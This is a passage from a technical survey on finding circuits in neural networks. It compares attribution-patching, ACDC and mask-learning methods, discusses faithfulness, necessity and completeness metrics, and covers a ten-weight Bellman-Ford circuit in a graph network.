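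Their remedy adds a term for the curvature of the whole network, which requires one more backward pass. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, this reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the change into five corrected steps reduced it to 3%. The method relies on the network's output varying smoothly, a reasonable assumption for the nonlinear functions in many transformers but not for ReLU or a minimum. Bellman-Ford's minimum is linear on either side of the switch between routes, so it has no curvature there and a single correction leaves the estimates at +3 and 0. Only splitting the change into steps improves them.

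EAP-GP, included in the CircuitKIT toolkit by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), replaces EAP-IG's straight-line path with one that follows the model's own output, and takes about twice as much computation. Relevance patching, which Li and Subramani used, changes only the rules for the backward pass, holding some factors constant.

### Learning a mask

A third approach chooses edges by optimisation. Each edge gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets its mixture of clean and corrupted activation. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, with one term in the objective keeping the output close to the full model's and another pushing the masks towards 0. After training, the masks are rounded to 0 or 1, and the edges with a mask of 1 form the circuit. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this to the edges between components.

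Learning the masks together avoids one failure of scoring edges separately. In the graph with two equal routes, suppose the objective adds 1 for each kept edge and 1 for each unit of error in the answer. The total is 2 if both edges into t are kept, 1 if one is kept, and 3 if neither is kept. The best mask therefore keeps one edge, but the objective doesn't determine which.

### From scores to a circuit

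ACDC and mask learning return a set of edges, while EAP and EAP-IG return a ranking, so researchers must still choose which edges to keep. The simplest rule keeps the n edges with the largest absolute scores. This can leave dangling edges, which start from a component with no incoming edges in the circuit or lead to one with no outgoing edges. The first kind of component receives only corrupted inputs, so it behaves as if it weren't in the circuit, and the second can't affect the answer. Hanna and colleagues repeatedly delete both kinds of edge until none remain.

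A greedy search can reduce the number of disconnected edges by building the circuit back from the output. At each step it adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. Every edge then has a route to the output, but some may have no route from the input. Integer programming can require both routes. It gives each edge a variable that is 1 if the edge is chosen and 0 otherwise, and maximises the total score of the chosen edges, subject to a limit on their number. It also requires every intermediate component with a chosen incoming edge to have a chosen outgoing edge, and vice versa.

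Suppose the edges in the four-node example have scores of 3 for a→t, 2.5 for s→b, 2 for b→t and 1 for s→a, and we want a circuit of two edges.

| Rule | Edges chosen | Edges left after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest scores | a→t, s→b | None |
| Greedy from the output | a→t, b→t | None |
| Integer programming | s→b, b→t | s→b, b→t |

In GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that pruning removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. With 1,000 edges, 807 survived for EAP and 916 for EAP-IG. EAP had scored the edge from the token encoding to the first feed-forward block too low, and much of the rest of the circuit depended on that edge.

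Ignoring the sign of a score when selecting edges keeps those that hurt the task as well as those that help. Keeping only the helpful edges gives a circuit that performs better, but it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower its logit. Hanna and colleagues keep these components because they are part of how the model behaves.

### How the methods compare

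Hanna and colleagues tested EAP, EAP-IG and real edge patching on six language tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, and their faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size when the task was to name the country for a given capital. But on the two-name task, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real edge patching quickly passed 0.8.

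EAP-IG did better than EAP on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most to a small circuit. Its errors were similar in size to EAP's, and over all edges its ranking agreed less well than EAP's with the ranking from real patching. Hanna and colleagues also showed that recovering the right components does not guarantee a working circuit. The smallest EAP circuit to include at least 90% of the components in the manually found two-name circuit had a faithfulness of 0.

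Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They computed faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measured the area between the resulting curve and a faithfulness of 1, where 0 is the best score. They also trained one model to contain a known circuit and measured the probability that a method ranks a random edge in that circuit above a random edge outside it, where 1 is the best score. The table shows selected results.

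| Method | Two names, GPT-2 small | Two names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too costly | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
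| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | too costly | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best on average, but its lead over EAP is small. Across eleven combinations of model and task, EAP-IG has a mean score of 0.068 and EAP 0.075 (lower is better), and EAP is ahead on three of them. Real patching did badly outside GPT-2 small, even though EAP only estimates its results. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they could only run it on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are removed together.

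The area score also gives little weight to small circuits. A method whose circuits fail completely with up to 1% of the edges and work perfectly with 2% or more would score about 0.015, close to the best results in the table. But Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, because smaller circuits are easier to understand. Methods whose benchmark scores differ by a few hundredths can therefore perform very differently at the sizes a researcher would study.

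In the benchmark, circuits of whole nodes did much worse than circuits of edges. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, the node version of EAP scored 0.38, compared with 0.03 for the edge version. The replacement values also mattered, since EAP scored 0.29 on the same task when it used average activations instead of values from a corrupted prompt. The test used corrupted prompts, which favours methods that do the same.

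In a shared task on the benchmark later in 2025, Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several methods, and also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning. Both approaches improved on the individual methods, and combining them worked best. In another entry, Nikankin and colleagues replaced greedy selection with integer programming.

All these comparisons give an edge one score for the whole prompt. EAP adds up its estimates over token positions, so an edge that scores +3 at one position and −3 at another totals 0. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* extends EAP to a larger graph with separate nodes for each position. To handle prompts of different lengths, it groups tokens into spans that play the same role, such as the first name in a sentence. Its circuits were more faithful for their size than those from methods that ignore position.

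Gradient estimates can also fail to find a faithful circuit. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, choose the right number of closing parentheses in a line of code. In preliminary tests, edge attribution patching did not find reasonably faithful circuits, so they patched attention heads directly and kept every feed-forward block in the circuit. They give no scores for the failed attempts and do not identify the cause. They also found that the models use many components that each favour several answers at once. Such a mechanism may be hard to isolate as a small set of edges with any method.

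### Learning to search

The methods so far start a new search for every behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, to train a single network to search for circuits. The network starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that score highest under EAP-IG. At each step it removes up to 30 edges, removes all the remaining outgoing edges of one component, or stops. Khadka rewarded the network for shrinking the circuit and penalised it for letting faithfulness fall below a target. After training on twelve behaviours, the network could find circuits for seven new ones, although adapting it to each new behaviour improved the results.

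Khadka also reran ACDC and greedy EAP-IG on ten behaviours, looking for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. Faithfulness here is based on KL divergence, so the values aren't comparable with those of Hanna and colleagues. The table shows the number of edges for four of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | ACDC | ACDC's forward passes | EAP-IG, greedy | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
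| Two names | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Later year | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 700 | 440 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | not reached with 3,000 | 290 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for eight of the ten behaviours, but it failed on naming capitals, where its faithfulness was only 0.72. The 2023 result in favour of EAP showed that EAP was better at ranking edges that people had already identified, which is a different goal from finding the smallest circuit that works.

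The learned search does not yet save any computation. It takes about 2,500 passes per behaviour, but adapting it to a new behaviour takes about 40,000 more, and the initial training took about 600,000. Its circuits do show errors in EAP-IG's ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges the search kept would have been missing from a circuit of the same size built from the edges with the highest EAP-IG scores, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours.

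Tan and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network to recognise circuits. The network takes a transformer's computation graph, along with activations and gradients from a clean and a corrupted prompt, and predicts which edges belong to the circuit. They trained it on 25 small transformers whose known circuits came from compiled programs. On 16 others, its median score was 0.946 on the same ranking measure that the benchmark used for its known circuit. Retraining it without message passing between edges lowered the median to 0.926, so information about neighbouring edges helped a little. A mask-learning method adapted from research on explaining graph networks scored 0.950 and needed no known circuits for training.

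These scores are similar to those of older methods. Tan and colleagues cite published medians of 0.910 for EAP-IG and 0.959 for ACDC on the benchmark that supplied most of the test cases. The largest computation graph among the 16 test cases had 1,520 edges, about a twentieth as many as GPT-2 small.

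## Faithfulness, necessity and minimality

Researchers mostly compare search methods by how well a circuit performs when the rest of the network is ablated. A circuit can perform well and still omit half of the mechanism or include parts that do nothing. Researchers therefore use four tests, though the names sometimes vary between papers.

### The four tests

Write F(S) for the network's average performance when only the components in S run normally and all the others carry replacement values. M is the whole network, C is the proposed circuit, M∖C is the network with the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the empty set, so F(∅) measures the fully ablated network. Faithfulness is the performance of the circuit alone, and necessity is the damage from removing it. Researchers usually scale both by the effect of ablating everything:

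faithfulness = ( F(C) − F(∅) ) / ( F(M) − F(∅) )

necessity = ( F(M) − F(M∖C) ) / ( F(M) − F(∅) )

An ideal circuit scores 1 on each. The necessity formula comes from *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), which calls the quantity "kill". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and several other papers use "completeness" to mean the share of performance that remains after the circuit is removed, which is 1 minus necessity.

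Wang and colleagues had given completeness a stricter meaning in 2022. They knock the same set of components K out of the circuit and out of the network, and require the two to perform alike whichever K they choose:

incompleteness(K) = | F(C∖K) − F(M∖K) |, small for every K ⊆ C

If K is empty, the completeness test compares the circuit with the full network, which is the faithfulness test. If K is the whole circuit, it compares the network without the circuit with the fully ablated network, which is the necessity test. A complete circuit therefore passes both.

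Minimality means that every component v in the circuit matters. The simplest check is to remove v and see whether performance drops. Wang and colleagues allow the researcher to remove another set K first:

minimality(v) = | F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) |, large for at least one K that leaves out v

The tests give different results on the four-node graph in which both routes have length 5. The components are the two messages that reach t. Each message is 5 in the clean run and 8 in the corrupted run, and the answer is the smaller of the two messages.

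| | Circuit with a's message only | Circuit with both messages |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the circuit alone | 5 | 5 |
| Faithfulness | 1 | 1 |
| Answer with the circuit removed | 5 | 8 |
| Necessity | 0 | 1 |
| Largest incompleteness | 3 | 0 |
| Minimal, removing one message | yes | no |
| Minimal, removing K first | yes | yes |

The circuit with one message is faithful but not necessary, because b's message alone gives the same answer. This circuit passes the simple minimality check, but the circuit with both messages fails it, since removing either message from the pair leaves the answer at 5. Under Wang and colleagues' version, we can remove b's message first, and then removing a's changes the answer from 5 to 8.

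High necessity does not guarantee completeness either. Suppose we add a node u, joined only to t by an edge of weight 1, and ask for the distance to u, which is 6 in the clean run and 9 in the corrupted run. A circuit consisting of a's message to t and t's message to u gives 6 on its own, and the network gives 9 without it. Faithfulness and necessity are therefore both 1, although the circuit is missing b's message. Knocking out a's message reveals the omission, because the circuit then gives 9 while the network still gives 6.

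A circuit can easily pass a necessity test if it contains a component that every route runs through, because removing that component alone breaks the computation. In *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind answers to individual prompts, removing any method's circuits made the network perform badly, although the methods differed clearly in how faithful their circuits were.

Completeness is the most demanding test and the hardest to run. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores, but a greedy search for the worst case found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's logit difference of 3.56. They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup name movers or the two heads that lower the right answer's logit. Its logit difference was within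 0.1 of the network's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. Faithfulness alone would therefore favor the smaller circuit, even though it was easier to prove incomplete with random subsets and whole classes of heads.

Other models have similar redundancy. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons for 16 story prompts had an average faithfulness of 1.01, and removing them reduced the probability of the predicted word to a median of 12% of its original value. For some prompts, though, removing a small circuit that reproduced the prediction left much of the probability in place. The 189-head circuit in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) performs better alone than the full model, but none of the heads that read the answer from the prompt's examples is individually necessary.

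### Averages and distances

Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on each of two inputs, the circuit gives 8 and 0, and the ablated network gives 0 on both. The network and the circuit both average 4, so the circuit's faithfulness is 100%, although it is wrong on both inputs. Averaging the per-input faithfulness scores, 200% and 0%, also gives 100%. The failure shows up in the average absolute error, which is 4, as large as the network's logit difference.

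Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this kind of spread in Wang and colleagues' two-name circuit. The circuit's published score is 87% of the network's logit difference, but scores on single prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent because the network's logit difference was close to zero. The effect of such values on the average depends on whether we divide before or after averaging. If the network's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 7 and the circuit's are 3 and 5, the ratio of the averages is 100%, but the average of the ratios, 300% and 71%, is 186%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the average of ratios. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst case as well as the average.

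The usual alternative to the normalised formula is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the network (p_M) and the circuit (p_C) give to every possible next token y:

KL = average over inputs of [ sum over y of p_M(y) · log( p_M(y) / p_C(y) ) ]

The KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different inputs can't cancel. It also covers tokens that the logit difference ignores. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6, "John" 0.1 and all other words 0.3, and the circuit gives them 0.06, 0.01 and 0.93. Both make "Mary" six times as likely as "John", so the logit difference is the same and the circuit scores 100%. The KL divergence is about 1.27 (counting the other words as one token), because the circuit gives most of its probability to words other than the two names.

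Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether predicting a name is part of the behaviour. Chen and colleagues report accuracy alongside KL divergence, since KL divergence can give too much weight to words unrelated to the task. It also has no upper limit, so a value of 1.27 is hard to interpret without the value for the fully ablated network.

Faithfulness exceeds 1 when the components outside the circuit lower the answer's score on balance, so that removing them raises it. Mueller and colleagues therefore summarise a series of circuits with two measures. CMD, the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, penalises scores above 1 as well as below it. CPR, the area under the curve, rewards any increase. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding circuits that do a task well and CMD for explaining the algorithm the model uses.

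*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components with negative effects. It does, but a circuit that contains those components without the ones they offset behaves differently from the network, and CMD measures this difference. Because both summaries give little weight to small circuits, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a logarithmic scale for circuit size.

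### Selected edges and whole components

A circuit is usually a set of edges, but many studies test it by keeping whole components. In source-level evaluation, every component with at least one selected outgoing edge keeps all of its outgoing edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges.

Take the original four-node graph with an extra edge a–b of weight 3, and direct every edge away from s. The answer is 5 in the clean run, and 6 in the corrupted run, where s–a has weight 5. Suppose a search selects s→a, s→b, a→b and b→t. It misses a→t, the last step of the shortest route, and includes a→b, which doesn't affect any distance.

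| Evaluation | Message from a to t | Message from b to t | Answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Edge-level | 8 (corrupted) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Source-level | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The useless edge a→b has a as its source, so source-level evaluation restores the edge the search missed and gives the circuit a perfect score. In language models the difference can reach 85 percentage points of accuracy, as in the experiments of Makou and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark allows circuits made of whole components but counts all of their outgoing edges towards the circuit's size, so a method gains nothing by listing components instead of edges.

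### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any faithfulness score: the size of the components, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether to patch the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as edges at particular token positions, but tested it by replacing the output of whole heads with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those positions instead, the median faithfulness score rose well above 100%. Ablating with resampled activations gave lower scores than ablating with averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores, while averaging over more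 prompts raised them.

Miller and colleagues found similar effects in two other circuits. One, in a four-layer transformer, completes variable names in the documentation of Python functions. Its edge-level scores were much higher when the replacement activations were averages than when they were resampled from other inputs, and restricting the circuit to its stated token positions lowered the scores. The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With resampling it got 0% of answers right, because the replacement values came from athletes in other sports and pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Replacing the whole network's activations with averages gave about 33%, the rate for guessing. Miller and colleagues note that the original researchers wanted to find where the recall happens, not a full circuit, so this result doesn't refute them.

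Miller and colleagues argue from these results that a set of prompts determines a best circuit only once the researcher has also chosen an ablation. Their clearest example is a small transformer compiled from a program that computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact.

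Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit but tested search methods based on resampling, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues left the edge out and adapted two of the three methods to ablate edges, as ACDC already did. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the two-name task, where zero ablation suits a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and ablation with averages over sentences with other names suits a circuit that only chooses between names.

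One reply is that stating the corruption defines the question being tested. A faithfulness score, like a patching score, depends on the inputs compared. It measures whether the circuit carries the information that the corruption removes, so two researchers who use different corruptions can get different circuits without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues largely accept this, and recommend stating the procedure exactly and testing edges with edge ablations and token positions with position-specific ones. But stating the corruption doesn't correct a mismatch between the circuit and its test, or errors that cancel in an average, and it doesn't guarantee that the question is worth asking.

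van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, ran into a question with an empty answer. They studied a transformer for symbolic regression, which reads a set of data points and writes a formula that fits them. They searched for the components that make it write particular operations, such as sine or addition. For addition and multiplication, replacing activations with averages gave circuits with no components at all. These operations are so common in the training data that the model falls back on them even when it is fully ablated. F(M) and F(∅) are then nearly equal, and the normalised formula divides by almost zero.

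They switched to resampling for these two operations, which lowered how often the fully ablated model ranked addition first to 16%, compared with 93% for the intact model. But addition was still among the ablated model's top three choices 99% of the time, so no circuit could pass a necessity test based on the top three.

Van Breda and Acar found 28 circuits and counted 13 as faithful, necessary and minimal. Each circuit contains between 40% and 78% of the model's components, so even these 13 do not isolate a small mechanism. One of the 13, the circuit for the logarithm, ranks the right operation first in 66% of cases, compared with 31% for the full model. Their definition of faithfulness allows a difference of at most 10 percentage points in either direction, so this circuit does not meet it.

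Resampling, which patches in values from another input, also gave larger circuits than averages did for several operations, including sine and the logarithm. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports the opposite for transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, where resampling made good scores easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits. These results fit Miller and colleagues' argument, because how much a replacement removes depends on what the other inputs have in common with the original. Because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, Seth and colleagues built six separate diagnostics into CircuitKIT.

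### Statistical tests

A faithfulness score of 0.87 doesn't by itself show whether a circuit is good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the criteria into statistical tests that each give a definite result. Three of the tests check for properties of an ideal circuit.

- Equivalence: the circuit outperforms the full network on about half of the inputs (between 40% and 60%).
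- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the network's scores have no statistical relationship to the full network's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they add random paths to the circuit and remove one of the new edges.

They applied these tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

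| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Two names, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Like an average, the equivalence test can hide large differences on individual inputs. If a circuit scores 8 and 0 on two inputs where the network scores 4 on both, it passes because it scores higher half of the time, while a circuit that scores slightly lower on every input fails. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not rule out that property, so both tests are easier to pass with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit passes.

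Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is a lower standard. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network, so they are far from arbitrary. But they are larger than necessary. The researchers could remove about half of the edges in the later-year circuit and about 20% in the two-name circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

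The comparison showed another problem with necessity, which was above 1 for both GPT-2 circuits when activations were replaced with values from matched prompts. Replacing the whole network's activations did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

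Removing a circuit may also damage components that serve many tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore take the damage to the task under study and subtract the average damage to other tasks. A component that every task needs, such as one that processes all the input tokens, would score high on necessity but close to zero on this measure.

### Finding the missing routes

Chen and colleagues trace incomplete circuits to OR structures, in which any one of several components is enough. They show that the smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of each AND and ADDER structure but only one edge of each OR. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every edge of each OR and ADDER but only one of each AND. This holds for components that feed the output directly, but in the five-node example above, removing t's message to u is enough by itself to destroy the behaviour,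 so the circuit doesn't have to include the OR at t.

A search that rewards only faithfulness and small size will therefore tend to drop backup routes. Chen and colleagues adapted ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning to use noising and denoising together, and tested them on three tasks in GPT-2 small with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the circuits found this way damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found with noising alone, though both kinds were about equally faithful. The difference in damage was largest for EAP, which finds no OR edges with noising alone.

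When Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds, those from the combined search also varied less than those from noising alone. With noising alone, ACDC and Edge Pruning may keep a different edge of an OR gate each time.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead hold some later components at their clean values during noising, so that these can't compensate for the components under test. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers appear more important than the main name movers under ordinary noising, with an effect of 0.74 compared with 0.14. Averaged over random choices of which components to hold fixed, the effects become 0.60 for the backup name movers and 1.16 for the main ones.

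Another approach is to search again after removing the circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with the circuits that four language models use to distinguish living from non-living things. After the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 was removed from each model, a new EAP-IG search found almost nothing. This is better evidence against a backup than a necessity score alone, though the search could still miss a backup spread over very many edges.

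## Circuits in graph networks trained on classical algorithms

For GPT-2 small, researchers can judge a circuit only by how the network behaves with and without it, because nobody knows the right circuit. Shortest-path networks are better understood because Nerem and colleagues proved that a graph network trained in a certain way must carry out Bellman-Ford, and their proof gives the number of weights it needs. Using MINAR, their adaptation of edge attribution patching (EAP) to graph networks, He and colleagues searched for the circuit in a network they had trained this way. As far as they know, this is the first automated circuit search for networks of this kind.

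### Scoring the connections

MINAR treats each neuron as a node of the computation graph and each weight between two neurons as an edge. The shortest-path network has two message-passing layers, each with a message network M and an update network U. In the first layer, M has two inputs (a neighbour's distance and an edge weight), 64 hidden units and 64 outputs. U takes those 64 outputs and the node's own distance as inputs, and has 64 hidden units and 8 outputs. The first layer therefore has 2×64 + 64×64 + 65×64 + 64×8 = 8,896 weights. The second layer has 9,344, so the computation graph has 18,240 edges.

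Every neuron has one activation per node of the input graph, so EAP gives each edge a separate score at each of those nodes. MINAR averages them:

score(i→j) = | average over graphs of (1/n) · sum over nodes v of ( z′ᵢ(v) − zᵢ(v) ) · ∇ⱼL(v) |

Here n is the number of nodes in the graph, zᵢ(v) and z′ᵢ(v) are neuron i's clean and corrupted activations at node v, and ∇ⱼL(v) is the gradient of the loss at node v with respect to neuron j. The absolute value is taken after averaging, so positive and negative scores at different nodes can cancel, as they do across token positions in a transformer. He and colleagues note that other ways of pooling the scores could replace the average.

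The corrupted graph differs from the clean one only in its features. Its nodes and edges are the same, so every clean activation has a counterpart at the same node. For shortest paths, He and colleagues set all edge weights to 0, changed the source's starting value from 0 to 1,000 (their stand-in for infinity), and changed every other node's from 1,000 to 0. On the four-node graph, Bellman-Ford then gives every node a distance of 0 after one step. In the earlier patching example, lengthening only s–a hid the role of b, a problem that changing every input avoids.

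To build a circuit, MINAR picks the highest-scoring edge not yet in the circuit, then adds whichever input-to-output path through that edge has the highest total score. It does this K times. Finding such a path is slow in general, but in a graph without cycles the time grows only linearly with the number of nodes and edges. Because the circuit consists of complete paths, it has no dangling edges to prune.

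Starting from the highest-scoring edge doesn't always give the highest-scoring path. With the earlier scores (3 for a→t, 2.5 for s→b, 2 for b→t and 1 for s→a) and K = 1, MINAR starts from a→t and returns s→a→t, which totals 4. Integer programming returned s→b→t, which totals 4.5. With K = 2, MINAR would add that path.

### Why a sparse network must run Bellman-Ford

Nerem and colleagues studied message-passing networks that aggregate with a minimum, on graphs where every node has an edge of weight 0 to itself. M and U each have m layers of weights, and the network has L message-passing layers. It learns to perform K steps of Bellman-Ford, with K no larger than L, by minimising

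loss = average error + η × (number of non-zero parameters)

The theorem concerns a small training set, which for K = 2 consists of thirteen graphs with at most six nodes. Suppose the network's loss is within ε of the lowest possible value, where ε < η < 1 / (2N(mL + mK + K)) and N is the number of reachable nodes in the training set. Then every distance the network computes, on a graph of any size, is between 1 − Nε and 1 + Nε times the true K-step distance. (The proof in the appendix gives 2Nε instead of Nε.) The only condition on the new graph is that its edge weights sum to less than the value used to represent infinity.

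The proof is a counting argument. It starts by showing that Bellman-Ford needs only mL + mK + K non-zero parameters. In each of K message-passing layers, M needs two parameters to add a neighbour's distance to the edge weight, and one in each of its other m − 1 layers to pass the sum on. In each of the L message-passing layers, U needs one parameter in each of its m layers.

The second part of the proof shows that no network with fewer parameters can fit the training graphs. One of these graphs is a single edge of weight 1. If any layer of any U contained only zeros, the two ends of that edge would have identical states from then on, and the network would give them the same distance.

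Another training graph has two parallel chains of nodes. For K = 2, the chains are v₀, v₁, v₂ and u₀, u₁, u₂, with v₀ as the source. Edges along a chain have weight 0, and edges that cross to the next node of the other chain have weight 1. The correct distances are 0 for v₂ and 1 for u₂. If the first layer ignored edge weights, v₁ and u₁ would have the same value after it, so v₂ and u₂ would receive the same messages in the second layer and end up equal. They would also end up equal if the second layer ignored edge weights. Both layers must therefore use both the neighbour's state and the edge weight.

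A network with this minimum number of parameters has only one number to pass along at each step, so each layer reduces to

h′(v) = μ · min over u of [ h(u) + ν·w(u,v) ]

The remaining training graphs, which are chains with different weights, force the factors μ and ν of successive layers to cancel. With two layers, this requires ν₁ = 1, μ₂ = 1/μ₁ and ν₂ = μ₁. If μ₁ is 2, the network stores 4 and 8 for a and b after the first step on the four-node graph, which are the distances 2 and 4 in units half as large. In the second step it computes ½ × (4 + 2×3) = 5 and ½ × (8 + 2×2) = 6 and keeps the smaller value, 5. The loss therefore determines the algorithm except for the scale in which the network stores distances.

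Gradient descent can't minimise a count of non-zero parameters, because the count doesn't change smoothly. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values (L1 regularisation), which also pushes parameters towards zero. A two-layer network trained this way on two steps of Bellman-Ford had a test error of 0.006, compared with 0.288 without the penalty. One-layer networks had a training error of 0.002 with or without the penalty, but their test errors were 0.00008 with it and 0.212 without it, so low training error alone didn't show that a network had learned the algorithm.

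The penalty also helped when the trained two-step network ran three times in a row, for a total of six steps. On graphs of 1,000 nodes, the error of the regularised network was 0.0035 after one run and 0.0041 after three. Without the penalty, the error rose from 0.018 to 0.095.

Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues point out that the theorem leaves open whether training gets close enough to the minimum. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) object that the theorem covers only one algorithm and relies on a penalty with no useful gradient. They prove a version for Bellman-Ford with a differentiable penalty and a smaller training set. They also give conditions under which graph networks can learn to approximate algorithms for other problems, including minimum spanning tree and knapsack, on inputs of any size, and show that standard message-passing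 networks cannot learn some tasks.

### The ten-edge circuit

He and colleagues trained their network on the same kind of graphs with L1 regularisation. Here m, L and K are all 2, so the formula gives 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 parameters. They tested the network on 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes, and MINAR found a circuit of exactly 10 edges.

| Network | Edges | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 18,240 | 0.0578 |
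| Circuit alone | 10 | 0.0545 |
| Circuit removed | 18,230 | 21,870.7 |

The circuit does slightly better alone, so the other 18,230 weights add a little error. Both tests delete weights, a form of zero ablation.

The last number in the table looks like a measure of enormous damage, but its size comes mostly from the loss formula. For each node within two steps of the source, the loss is

| 1 − (true distance) / (output) |

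and He and colleagues add this up over the nodes and average over the graphs. (They must treat the source separately, since its distance is 0.) Suppose the true distance is 5.

| Output | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 4.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 4,999 |

The loss for a node stays below 1 however far the output is above the true distance, but it grows without limit as the output approaches 0. A loss of 21,870 therefore means that some outputs were almost 0, which is expected when deleted weights feed zeros into a minimum. A network that answered 1,000 for every node would be just as useless, but its loss would be below 1 per node. Although the result shows that the network can't compute distances without the circuit, the size of the increase, a factor of about 380,000, doesn't mean much.

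The exact match with the theorem is good evidence that the search found the right circuit, but weaker evidence for attribution patching. He and colleagues found the same 10 edges by scoring each weight by its size, without corrupted inputs or gradients, evidently because regularisation had left the circuit's weights larger than the rest. Only scoring by the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight failed, because it needed 12 edges.

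They repeated the experiment from four other random initialisations. Each time, the circuit did the same computation with different neurons. This is expected because the 64 hidden units in a layer are interchangeable before training, so any of them can come to encode the distance.

### How the circuit shrinks during training

The full network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), around when its training loss levelled off. But the 10 weights of the final circuit did not do well on their own until about epoch 3,000. At epoch 1,000, the circuit that MINAR found had 73 edges and a test loss of 0.0578. At epoch 2,000 it had 31 edges and a loss of 0.0565, and by epoch 3,000 the final circuit had appeared.

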